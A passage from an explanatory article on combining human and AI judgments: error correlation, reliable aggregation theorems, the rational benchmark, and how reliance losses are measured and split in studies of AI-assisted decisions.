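When the two abilities are equal, R reduces to a√(2/(1 + r)). With only two labels, the formula gives the percentages in the table above.

The estimated correlation was about 0.4 for a person with a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. The difference arises partly because people and networks had trouble with different photographs. At least four of the five networks recognized some photographs that at most one of six people did, and all six people correctly labeled, with high confidence, others that at most one network got right. By the formula for equally able sources, a person and a network are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and two people or two networks to about 1.2.

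Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as complementary only if it is more accurate than both two people and two networks. Elsewhere in this literature, complementarity usually means beating the better single party, which is easier. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, in the Gaussian model with two answers and correlations of 0.4 for the mixed pair and 0.7 for two people or two AIs. The mixed pair is right 80.7% of the time, which beats the AI alone but not two such AIs, which would reach 81.9%. A hospital that already uses the AI should compare the mixed pair with the AI alone if it is deciding whether to add a doctor, and with two AIs if it is choosing between a doctor and a second program.

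Under the strict definition, complementarity requires the person and the network to be nearly equal in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues made 320 comparisons across noise levels, retraining lengths and pairs of networks, and found complementarity in what they call a relatively narrow band. In the two-answer example, a person paired with the 80% AI would need to be right between 75% and 86% of the time. If the person's scores were independent of the AI's, the range would widen to between 64% and 98%. It would still have limits because a second copy of a much stronger judge adds more than a weak judge of another kind.

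The researchers also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. The error model is a set of corrections for each category, similar to a confusion matrix. The table gives the accuracy of mixed pairs in percent, averaged over the five networks and ordered from the least noisy images to the noisiest.

| What the combination uses | Least noise | Second level | Third level | Most noise |
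|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error model, human and machine confidence | 93.3 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 74.8 |
| Human and machine confidence | 92.7 | 89.9 | 84.1 | 72.2 |
| Error model and machine confidence | 92.8 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| Machine confidence only | 92.5 | 89.5 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
| Error model and human confidence | 91.1 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 70.1 |
| Human confidence only | 90.3 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 68.6 |
| Error model only | 90.1 | 87.2 | 80.5 | 67.4 |
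| Labels only | 89.5 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 63.6 |

Machine confidence matters most. The full model loses between 2.2 and 4.7 points without it, and between 0.4 and 1.0 without human confidence. Much of this difference is probably because the network gives a probability for all 16 labels, while the person gives one rating for one label. The value of human confidence also depends on what other information the analyst has. On the noisiest images, it adds 5.0 points to labels alone, but only 1.0 point when the analyst already has the error model and machine confidence.

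The model has one set of parameters for everyone, as do the confusion matrices fitted to the same images. The correlations therefore describe an average person and a network on distorted photographs, and there is no reason to expect a correlation of 0.4 in radiology or law.

### When a higher correlation helps

More correlation always lowers the combined accuracy of two equally able judges, but not always when one is much weaker. Steyvers and colleagues prove that raising the correlation lowers a mixed pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger's. At that ratio the weaker judge adds nothing, and above it the pair's accuracy rises again.

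In the Gaussian model, an AI that is right 80% of the time has an ability of 0.84, and a person who is right 60% of the time has an ability of 0.25, or 0.30 times the AI's.

| Correlation of scores | Best combination is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% |
| 0.3 | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 83.3% |
| 0.9 | 92.4% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the person's score contains almost no information about the answer but a lot about what is distorting the AI's score. The best rule *subtracts* about four-fifths of the person's score from the AI's. For example, if the same shadow on a scan misleads both, and the person reacts to little else, the person's score mostly measures the shadow, so subtracting part of it makes the AI's score more accurate.

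A clinic seems unlikely to use this rule, because it would treat a doctor's growing suspicion as a reason to doubt the diagnosis, and it works only if someone has measured the correlation accurately. If we allow only monotone rules, which never count a judge's confidence against their answer, a weaker judge can help only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger's. At the correlation of 0.4 found for people and networks, a person paired with an 80% accurate AI would have to be right more than 63% of the time to add anything. At exactly 63%, a formula that assumes independence would be right 78.9% of the time, which is worse than using the AI alone.

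*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that when the correlation between the two parties' mistakes is above a critical level, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better party. The paper puts this threshold at 0.8 for two parties who are each right 80% of the time. (This is a different team from the Guo and colleagues who defined the value of rational complementation.)

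This claim conflicts with the Gaussian result, even though the paper's model of confidence is also Gaussian. In that model, each party's confidence reveals its score, so the claim applies to adding the scores. When the correlation between mistakes is 0.8, the correlation between scores is about 0.96, and adding the scores gives the right answer 80.2% of the time. The gain is tiny, but it disappears only at a correlation of 1.

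Their own proof leads to the same conclusion. It sets the threshold at the correlation where, when the parties disagree, the best use of confidence does no better than always picking the more accurate party. When the parties are equally accurate, always picking one of them is right in half the disagreements, and confidence improves on that at any correlation below 1. Their general formula for the threshold gives 3.2 at 80% accuracy, above the maximum possible correlation of 1, and they describe it as exact only near 50% accuracy. Their formula for team accuracy gives 97.7% for two independent parties at 80%, but both are wrong in 4% of cases, so the oracle bound is 96%.

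Their data are easier to accept than the theorem. Among 4,000 pairings of a person and a network, combining the two added 4.2 points on average when the correlation was below their threshold and 0.3 points, too small to tell from zero, when it was above. The Gaussian model also predicts that gains shrink as mistakes overlap more. A manager could reasonably decide not to pay for a highly correlated second opinion, but the data don't show that a gain is impossible.

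### Combining without knowing the overlap

So far the decision-maker has known the correlation. When they don't, the theorem by Peng and colleagues applies. Two or more parties each give a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a collaboration strategy is a fixed function that takes these probabilities and returns yes or no. The strategy is *reliable* if, in every situation with calibrated parties, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate of them. It is *non-collaborative* if it returns one fixed party's answer whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, with a fixed answer for when that party's probability is exactly 50%. The theorem states that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

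The proof builds a situation in which a given strategy fails. If the strategy is to average the two probabilities, it produces 24 patients like these.

| Patients | Person's probability of illness | AI's probability | Truth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | Ill | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | Healthy | 30% |
| 7 | 0% | 30% | Healthy | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | Ill | 45% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | Healthy | 30% |
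| 7 | 30% | 0% | Healthy | 15% |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person gives five patients a 60% chance of being ill, and three of them are. The person gives ten others a 30% chance, and three of those are ill. The same counts hold for the AI. Each alone is right about 19 of the 24 patients, or 79%. The average of their probabilities never reaches 50%, so averaging classifies everyone as healthy and is right about 18, or 75%. Following whichever of the two is more confident gives the same 75%.

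Someone who knew how the two sets of probabilities fit together would be right every time, because all the patients with one report of 60% and one of 30% are ill. The rational benchmark here is therefore 100%, but reaching it from the two reports requires knowing what the combination means. Suppose that in another hospital, 14 healthy patients get 60% from the person and 30% from the AI, 21 ill patients get 60% from the person and 100% from the AI, and 6 ill patients get 100% from the person and 30% from the AI. The person and the AI are still calibrated, but every patient with reports of 60% and 30% is healthy. A rule that uses only the two numbers must give the same answer in both hospitals, so it will be wrong in one of them.

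The only exception is a party who is completely certain. A calibrated party who says 0% or 100% is always right, so it is safe to follow them even when the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest on this basis that one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious errors. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the outcome may happen much less than 95% of the time in the cases where the other party disagrees.

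The theorem is about the worst case and does not imply that averaging usually fails. It covers only yes-or-no questions, fixed rules without randomness, and accuracy as the measure. Under the Brier score, averaging can never do worse than the worse party. In the table, the average has a Brier score of 0.104, while each party alone has 0.138. The average is therefore a better probability estimate than either party's own, even though it gives a less accurate answer when rounded to yes or no.

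### Playing it safe

For a cautious decision-maker without data on the overlap, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, look for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff over all possible correlations, assuming the decision-maker knows how good each source is separately. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that strategy is to use the best single source and ignore the others.

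In their example, a treatment is worth 30 points to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient, and the two diseases are equally common. One study found that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients cough. Another found that 50% of Covid patients and 10% of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together. Treating everyone who coughs earns an average of 8.5 points across all patients, and treating everyone with a fever earns 6.5.

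Treating anyone with either symptom raises the payoff to 8.75 if the symptoms are independent within each disease. But if every Covid patient with a fever also coughs, and no flu patient has both symptoms, then including patients with a fever adds only flu patients, and the payoff falls to 7.5. Even a doctor who knew about this pattern could earn only 8.5, so no strategy can guarantee more. Under the most favorable pattern, a doctor who knew it could earn 10. The rational benchmark is therefore between 8.5 and 10, depending on how the symptoms overlap within each disease, which neither study recorded.

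With more than two actions, it can be safe to use several sources, each for the decision it suits best. If there is also a flu treatment with mirror-image payoffs, relying on the cough for the Covid treatment and on the fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17 points, while relying on either symptom alone guarantees 15. For a person and an AI, this would mean splitting a decision into parts and letting each party settle the part it judges better.

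*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a less extreme kind of ignorance. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments and compare its predictions with her own. To learn how good the model's predictions are, she has to run the experiments. She knows how good her own predictions are and how they relate to the model's, but not how the model's predictions relate to the actual results.

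If she knew everything, any information in the model's predictions beyond her own would help. Without that knowledge, she can be sure of a gain, measured by average squared error, only if

γ < δ × N

Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the model's, δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between its predictions and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in her predictions that is noise. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.) If her predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, N is 36%. At 0.95 it is about 10%, so a better scientist can tolerate much less shared error before the model's help stops being safe. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, a small adjustment toward the model is always safe.

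Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments, where both had predicted the size of the effects, and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. Part of the correlation on ForecastBench is probably unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen puts every forecast off in the same direction. On ForecastBench, the cautious combination of the two forecasts had the same squared error as the person's recalibrated forecast, 0.154. On the survey experiments, it lowered the error slightly, from 0.00524 to 0.00510.

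Changing the prompt to make the model's errors less like people's mostly had little effect. On the survey experiments, asking for contrarian reasoning turned the correlation between the model's errors and people's negative, to −0.34, but raised the model's own squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining people with this less accurate model gave the lowest error of all the combinations tried, 0.00490.

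## How is the rational benchmark computed for a real experiment?

The data from a finished experiment on people and AI include the person's answer, the AI's answer and the right answer for every case. A researcher can use them to estimate how signals and outcomes are related, and then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would have done. This is easier than the task of Byun and Wilder's scientist, who had to decide how far to trust a language model before she knew how her experiments would turn out.

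### The five parts of a decision problem

The calculation needs an exact description of the task. In their study of AI reliance, Guo and colleagues describe a task by its state, signal, data-generating model, actions and scoring rule. The state is the unknown fact that determines how well a decision turns out. The data-generating model is the joint probability distribution of states and signals. The actions are the decision-maker's options, and the scoring rule sets the payoff.

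The worked example is an imaginary experiment in which 200 people predict whether defendants will be re-arrested. Each person judges 20 defendants alone, then judges the same 20 again with an AI's prediction and one of two kinds of explanation. Every right answer in the second round earns $0.50, and the experiment produces 4,000 final decisions.

The ideal decision-maker has a simpler problem than the participants, and only chooses whose prediction to adopt.

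| Part | Participant's problem | Ideal decision-maker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the defendant is re-arrested | The same, plus the person's and the AI's predictions |
| Data-generating model | Distribution of profiles, outcomes and predictions | The same |
| Actions | Predict re-arrest or no re-arrest | Adopt the person's prediction or the AI's |
| Signal | Profile, AI's prediction, explanation | Profile, person's first prediction, AI's prediction |
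| Scoring rule | $0.50 if right, nothing if wrong | $0.50 if the adopted prediction is right, nothing if wrong |

The first round is essential to this design. If participants saw the AI's prediction before answering, their answers would already contain some of the AI's information, and the researcher could not tell what the participants could contribute themselves.

### The formulas

The rational baseline is the payoff from the best single policy:

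R∅ = max_a E[S(a, θ)]

Here a is the action, θ is the state, S is the scoring rule and E is the average over all cases. The rational benchmark lets the action depend on the signal v:

R = E_v [ max_a E[S(a, θ) | v] ]

To read this formula, start from the inside. For each signal, find the average payoff of each action among the cases with that signal, and keep the higher one. Then average over all the signals. The value of rational complementation is the difference:

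Δ = R − R∅

Suppose the participants and the AI are as accurate as the pair in the earlier yes-or-no example, and both report their confidence. Always adopting the AI's prediction earns 0.80 × $0.50, or 40 cents a decision. Choosing according to both parties' confidence earns 0.8625 × $0.50, or about 43.1 cents. The difference, about 3.1 cents a decision, is the value of rational complementation. If one kind of explanation earned participants a cent more per decision than the other, that seemingly trivial amount would be about a third of the most anyone could gain by combining the two predictions.

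### From charts to AI advice

Wu and colleagues devised these measures to evaluate charts. In their parking lot example, the manager gains 2.27 points a night by using the forecast. They call this gain, the difference between benchmark and baseline, the value of information. Guo and colleagues kept the formulas but changed the actions from salting or not salting to following the person or the AI.

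Wu and colleagues used the measures to check whether published experiments could have shown what their designers wanted to learn. In one experiment, people looked at charts of predicted bus arrival times and decided when to leave for the stop. The original researchers reported that with one type of chart, about 80% of decisions would earn more than 90% of the best possible payoff. But a traveler who ignored the charts and always left at the best fixed time would earn 90% to 96% of the best possible payoff, depending on the scenario. Participants also had little financial reason to use the charts, since reading them perfectly would have raised their earnings by less than 8%.

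The same check is useful for studies of AI advice. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments. The benchmark was therefore only slightly above the baseline, and the experiment was poorly suited to finding complementarity. Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from a law school admission test. People with the AI beat the baseline under every type of explanation, but they closed only a small part of the gap to the benchmark.

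### Why more information never hurts an ideal decision-maker

An extra signal cannot lower the benchmark, since an ideal decision-maker can ignore it. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible set of actions and payoffs. This is true exactly when someone with the better source could reproduce the other from it, possibly using random numbers, without knowing the truth. The other source is then called a garbling of the better one. For example, a forecast that gives only "high" or "low" risk of frost is a garbling of one that gives the exact probability. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the result to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes.

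Most pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. In the earlier Covid example, neither the cough nor the fever is a garbling of the other, so which one is more useful depends on the treatment's costs and benefits.

Garbling is also why most explanations of an AI's output don't raise the benchmark. Suppose a program predicts that a hotel review is fake and highlights the words that most influenced the prediction. The highlights depend only on the review and the prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who has both could work them out. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that such an explanation doesn't raise the benchmark. For the same reason, the AI's prediction doesn't raise it if the decision-maker can see everything the AI used to make the prediction.

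People cannot extract all the information in a review, so an explanation may still help them. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of Lai and Tan's data, highlighting the words that mattered to the AI's prediction raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is genuine, so they must have changed how people used the review or the AI's prediction.

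Extra information can also make people's decisions worse. Amin and colleagues show that this can happen when a person treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though it is partly based on facts the person has already considered.

### Estimating the benchmark from data

When there are few possible signals, the researcher can apply the formula directly. They group the observations by signal, check whether the person or the AI was right more often in each group, use the more accurate one's predictions for the whole group, and average the payoffs.

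This fails when the signals include something as varied as a defendant's profile. If no two defendants have the same profile, each profile comes with only one outcome. The simulated decision-maker then adopts whichever prediction turned out to be right, so the computed benchmark is the oracle bound. Showing each defendant to 20 participants doesn't help, because the defendant still has only one outcome. Guo and colleagues describe this as overfitting and use the result as an upper bound on the benchmark.

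Overfitting can be severe even when groups contain several cases. Suppose the person and the AI disagree on a set of yes-or-no questions, and nothing in the signals indicates who is right. Each is right half the time, so no rule can do better than 50% on new cases. But a researcher who looks at the results and picks whichever was right more often in each group will estimate the benchmark at above 50%.

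| Disagreements per group | Estimated accuracy | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 25 | 58% | 50% |
| 101 | 54% | 50% |

Guo and colleagues compute a lower bound by coarsening the signals, or merging similar ones into a limited number of groups. They use k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into k clusters so that each item is close to the center of its cluster. The coarsened signals are a garbling of the originals, so the best payoff they allow cannot exceed the true benchmark.

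The researcher must still choose the number of groups. Too few groups lose useful information, and too many bring back the overfitting. Guo and colleagues use cross-validation. They choose the best action for each group using one random part of the data, measure the payoff on the other part, and look for a number of groups that gives a high payoff without a large gap between the two parts. The 2025 paper on explanations makes this rule explicit by trying a range of group numbers, such as 50 to 500, rejecting any for which the payoff falls by 0.01 or more on the held-out part, and keeping the best of the rest. It computes the final figure from both parts together, so that figure can still be slightly too high.

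In the yes-or-no example, putting all the cases in one group gives an estimate of 80%. Two groups based on the AI's confidence give 85%, and four groups based on both parties' confidence give 86.25%. Treating every case as unique gives 95%. If the cases contain further clues about who is right, the true benchmark lies between 86.25% and 95%. More data would narrow this range by allowing finer groups.

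It therefore matters which bound a study reports. Guo and colleagues based the main results of their reanalyses on the upper bound, then repeated the analyses with coarsened signals and reached the same conclusions. Repeating them was most important for the law school questions, because an upper bound exaggerates how much room for improvement remains. For the hotel reviews, even the upper bound was only slightly above the baseline.

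The last step is to measure uncertainty by bootstrapping. The researcher draws a random sample from the 4,000 observations, recalculates the baseline and the benchmark, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimates depend on which observations happened to be in the data. The spread does not reveal overfitting, since an estimate that treats every case as unique will be too high in every sample. Because each participant supplies 20 related observations, resampling whole participants is safer than resampling single observations.

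A skilled participant could also exceed a benchmark calculated from coarsened signals, because participants usually see the original scans or texts, which contain details that coarsening leaves out. Guo and colleagues therefore advise showing participants the coarsened signals, although this makes the task less like the real one.

### Choices that move the benchmark

The analyst first chooses the signals. In the hotel review experiment, the person and the AI each answered only "genuine" or "deceptive". Their answers have just four possible combinations, too few for a meaningful benchmark, so Guo and colleagues also included the text of the review as a signal.

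Leaving out one signal can also make another look worthless. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two random bits, where the right answer is yes if the bits differ. Knowing only one bit doesn't help predict the answer, but the two together determine it.

When a person may have noticed something that nobody recorded, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest adding the person's unaided decision to the signals as a stand-in for the missing information. If the benchmark rises, the decision probably contains information that the recorded features lack. The new benchmark may still be too low, because a yes-or-no decision is a crude summary of what the person saw.

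The benchmark also depends on which actions the decision-maker can choose. On a yes-or-no question, restricting the decision-maker to the person's and the AI's recommendations matters only when the two agree, because when they disagree, both possible answers are available. On a numerical question, the restriction can greatly lower the benchmark's performance.

Suppose a nurse and a program each predict how many days patients will stay in the hospital. Each prediction is either two days too high or two days too low, with equal probability, and their errors are independent. The penalty is the squared error. For a patient who will stay 10 days, four pairs of predictions are equally likely.

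| Nurse | Program | Squared error of either prediction | Average of the two | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A decision-maker who must adopt one of the two predictions always has a squared error of 4, so the baseline, the benchmark and even the oracle bound are all 4, and the value of rational complementation is zero. Averaging the two predictions cuts the mean squared error to 2. If all lengths of stay over a wide range are equally likely, no other rule does better, so 2 is the benchmark for a decision-maker who may give any number.

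Amin and colleagues give a general formula for such problems. Under squared error, the value of a signal is the outcome's variance minus the average variance that remains after seeing the signal. Here one prediction leaves a variance of 4 and both together leave 2, so the second prediction is worth 2. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between two recommendations in their study of reliance may not suit numerical answers, and they leave extending it to future work. The formula in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* already lets the decision-maker choose any available action.

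Changing the payoff can make a useful signal worthless. Suppose the parking lot's manager earned one point for every night on which salting matched the weather, and nothing otherwise. The chance of frost is never above 16%, whatever the forecast, so the manager should never salt and would be right on 92% of nights with or without the forecast. The forecast was worth 2.27 points a night under the original payoff, but would be worth nothing under this one.

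Sometimes the right payoff is unclear. For example, doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend repeating the calculation for many payoffs, each with a different threshold (the probability at which the best action changes), and reporting the lowest value of information. This is a demanding test. In the parking lot example, the lowest value is zero because some managers would need more than a 16% chance of frost before salting. The method is more useful for comparing two sources on a yes-or-no question. If one source does at least as well as the other at every threshold, it is at least as good for every payoff.

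### Can an experiment show that people decided badly?

The ideal decision-maker knows the payoff and how the signals relate to the outcome, but participants in experiments often don't. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that experiments that don't give participants this information cannot show human error.

One example is an imaginary study in which 500 people decide whether to book flights. An AI that is right 80% of the time predicts whether each flight will be delayed and states its confidence. Participants start with $10 and lose $0.50 whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Those who also see explanations follow the AI's wrong predictions more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

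But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, or whether the stated confidence accounts for which prediction the AI made. Suppose that when the AI is 80% confident, three quarters of its predictions are "on time" and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are "delayed" and are right only 50% of the time. The 80% is correct on average but too high for a prediction of "delayed". Participants had no way to find this out, so following the prediction was not a mistake. Hullman and colleagues recommend that the researchers state the confidence for the particular prediction, or show participants a sample of past flights with their predictions and outcomes.

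One review examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. All 39 that had tasks with a definable right answer drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Four others did not report enough detail to tell. Many studies also judged people by a different standard from the one that set their pay. Only 7 of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule for both, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee.

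Some researchers leave out details on purpose, because people outside the laboratory also have to rely on their own experience. Hullman and colleagues reply that people do not bring their everyday goals and beliefs into an experiment unchanged. A participant who must guess how often flights are delayed will score well only if the guess happens to match the researcher's data. When participants bring relevant knowledge, researchers can record their unaided predictions and include them in the signals, as Guo and colleagues do.

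Another objection is that real people are not rational Bayesians. Hullman and colleagues answer that they use the ideal decision-maker as a standard for measuring performance, and do not expect people to behave like one. Hullman adds in a 2024 blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, that some researchers seem to distrust anything called "rational". A different criticism, known as value collapse, is that giving everyone one clear target suppresses differences in what people care about. Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers may want to study those differences, but say that such studies are descriptive and should not judge people's decisions as good or bad.

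A randomized experiment with a vague task can still show that people were more accurate with an AI than without it. The rational benchmark also remains a valid upper limit on performance, whatever the participants knew. But a researcher can attribute a shortfall to poor judgment only if the participants had enough information to do better.

The benchmark is hardest to compute when nobody can fully specify the problem. A reader of Hullman's post had studied hospital patients whose condition suddenly worsens. The possible actions range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling a resuscitation team, and the right answer is often unknowable because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Hullman and colleagues limit their framework to tasks with an identifiable right answer, so it offers no benchmark for such decisions until researchers find a way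 to define one.

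## Which losses could better reliance recover?

When a task has an identifiable right answer, the benchmark shows how far a team fell short but not why. One doctor may rely on a good program too rarely, while another may follow it about as often as is sensible but on the wrong patients. More trust in the program would help the first doctor but do little for the second. The usual way of scoring people's reliance on AI mixes these problems together, along with errors that nobody could have avoided.

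### Judging people by how things turned out

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) shows that researchers still use a standard only the oracle could meet, which is to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) turns this standard into two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. A person who always met the standard would score 100% on both.

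In the earlier example, where the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the ideal decision-maker scores 92% on relative AI reliance and only 52.5% on relative self-reliance. A researcher who expected 100% would conclude that this decision-maker trusts the AI far too much.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance and object that it depends on luck. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, and an AI predicts that neither will default. One repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately in one case and over-relied in the other, though nothing distinguished the applicants when the officer decided. Similarly, someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time counts as over-relying whenever the AI is wrong.

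Some researchers prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when it is expected to do better than the person. Someone who knows only the past accuracy of both can do no better than the rational baseline. They can do better if they also know something about the case. For example, photographers trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. It also helps to know what kinds of errors the AI makes. If it rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive findings and closely check only the negative ones.

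Outcome grading can also lead researchers to the wrong remedy. Suppose a team follows the AI in a randomly chosen 72.9% of the cases where the AI and the person disagree. In 100 cases, the team accepts wrong advice about 11 times and rejects right advice about 5 times, so a researcher who counted these errors would diagnose over-reliance. But the team is right only 78.6% of the time, and it would be right 80% of the time if it always followed the AI. Guo and colleagues note the same contradiction in published studies. Teams do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow it more, but researchers blame the loss on people accepting the AI's mistakes.

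Sometimes a score for appropriate reliance rises only because people follow the AI more. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the researchers counted this as support for the hypothesis that explanations increase appropriate reliance. But people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers caution that the explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad.

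### The reliance level

Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation:

γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

Here, a is the final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation, and y_H is the answer the person would give without it. Cases where y_AI and y_H agree don't count, because a decision that matches both doesn't show which one the person followed.

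The appropriate reliance level is the ideal decision-maker's. A person who relies on the AI more than this over-relies on it, and a person who relies on it less under-relies on it. Over-reliance depends on someone's overall rate of reliance, so a single unlucky decision can't establish it.

The table covers 4,000 cases of the 75%/80% example. The person and the AI disagree in 1,400 of them. The rows sort these disagreements by the AI's advantage, from greatest to least.

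| Person | AI | Disagreements | AI is right | Person is right | Reliance level if the AI is followed in this row and all rows above | Accuracy at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Sure | 410 | 380 | 30 | 29.3% | 83.75% |
| Sure | Sure | 140 | 95 | 45 | 39.3% | 85% |
| Unsure | Unsure | 470 | 260 | 210 | 72.9% | 86.25% |
| Sure | Unsure | 380 | 65 | 315 | 100% | 80% |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first three rows, which hold 1,020 of the 1,400 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 72.9%. The oracle would follow the AI only in the 800 disagreements where the AI is right, or 57.1% of the total. Someone who aimed for the oracle's rate would therefore follow the AI less often than is best.

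The last column is the mis-reliant rational benchmark. It is the best result open to a decision-maker who must follow the AI at a given rate but may choose the cases:

R_m(γ) = max E[S(a(v), θ)], subject to Pr[a = AI | disagreement] = γ

To calculate the benchmark, a researcher ranks a participant's cases by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the participant's own. A simulated decision-maker then follows the AI's advice from the top of the list down, stopping once it has done so as often as the participant did.

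The column also shows why it helps to measure reliance by how much it lowers the score. A person who follows the AI in 39% of disagreements is far from the appropriate level but could still score 85%, only 1.25 points below the benchmark. A person who follows it in every disagreement is closer to the appropriate level but loses 6.25 points. If neither the person nor the AI has any useful information, every reliance level is equally good.

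### Two recoverable losses and one that is not

The shortfall between the benchmark R and the team's actual performance B now splits in two:

R − B = (R − R_m) + (R_m − B)

The first bracket is the reliance loss, the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The second is the discrimination loss, the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it.

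| Team | Follows the AI in | Accuracy | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 72.9% of disagreements | 86.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80% | 6.25 | 0 |
| Always follows the person | 0% | 75% | 11.25 | 0 |
| Follows the AI at random | 72.9% | 78.6% | 0 | 7.6 |
| Mixed team | 80% | 82.5% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The team that follows the AI at random has the ideal reliance level, so its whole shortfall is discrimination loss. The team that always follows the AI makes no choices between cases, so its whole shortfall is reliance loss. The mixed team from the earlier example scored 82.5%. Assuming it followed the AI in 80% of disagreements, it could have scored 84.6% at that rate.

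Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the value of rational complementation, here 6.25 points, to compare tasks with different payoffs. The results for the mixed team are 0.26 and 0.34. For the random team, the discrimination loss is 1.22, which is above 1 because the team did worse than the baseline.

Every team in the table also has the information loss of 8.75 points between the benchmark and the oracle bound. Discrimination loss is different because the team already has the signals needed to avoid it. If the person is sure and right, the AI is unsure and wrong, and the team follows the AI, the error is recoverable because their confidence levels indicated the better answer. If both are unsure and the person happens to be right, following the AI is still the best policy, and the resulting error is part of the information loss. The two errors look the same in hindsight because the team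 accepted wrong advice in both cases.

"Recoverable" means only that someone who knew how the signals relate to the outcome could avoid the loss. Real people may fail to avoid it because they misjudge when the AI is likely to be right or when they themselves are. Information about the AI's reliability on different kinds of case would help with the first problem, and feedback on people's own accuracy would help with the second. If people mainly err by following the AI too often or too rarely, telling them its overall accuracy may be enough. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an intervention aimed at one loss will probably change the other.

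### An AI that people should nearly always have followed

Guo and colleagues applied the split to three published experiments, starting with one on hotel reviews. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, assigned 80 online workers to each level of help from a program, and each worker judged 20 reviews. Workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, and the program was right 87% of the time. Showing workers the program's answer raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Also shading the words that mattered most to the program raised it to 72.5%, and stating the program's accuracy instead of shading raised it to 74.6%. Lai and Tan concluded that people did better, and trusted the program more, when it intervened more strongly.

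Even the most accurate group was 12 points below the baseline, which anyone could have reached by copying the program's answers. The benchmark was barely higher than the baseline.

The mis-reliant benchmark was also below the baseline for every kind of explanation. Participants followed the program so seldom that even choosing perfectly when to follow it, at the same rate, would have been less accurate than always following it. Their reliance loss was therefore larger than the most an ideal decision-maker could have gained by combining the participants' judgments with the program's. Dividing the losses by such a tiny gain makes them look enormous, so the loss in percentage points is easier to interpret here.

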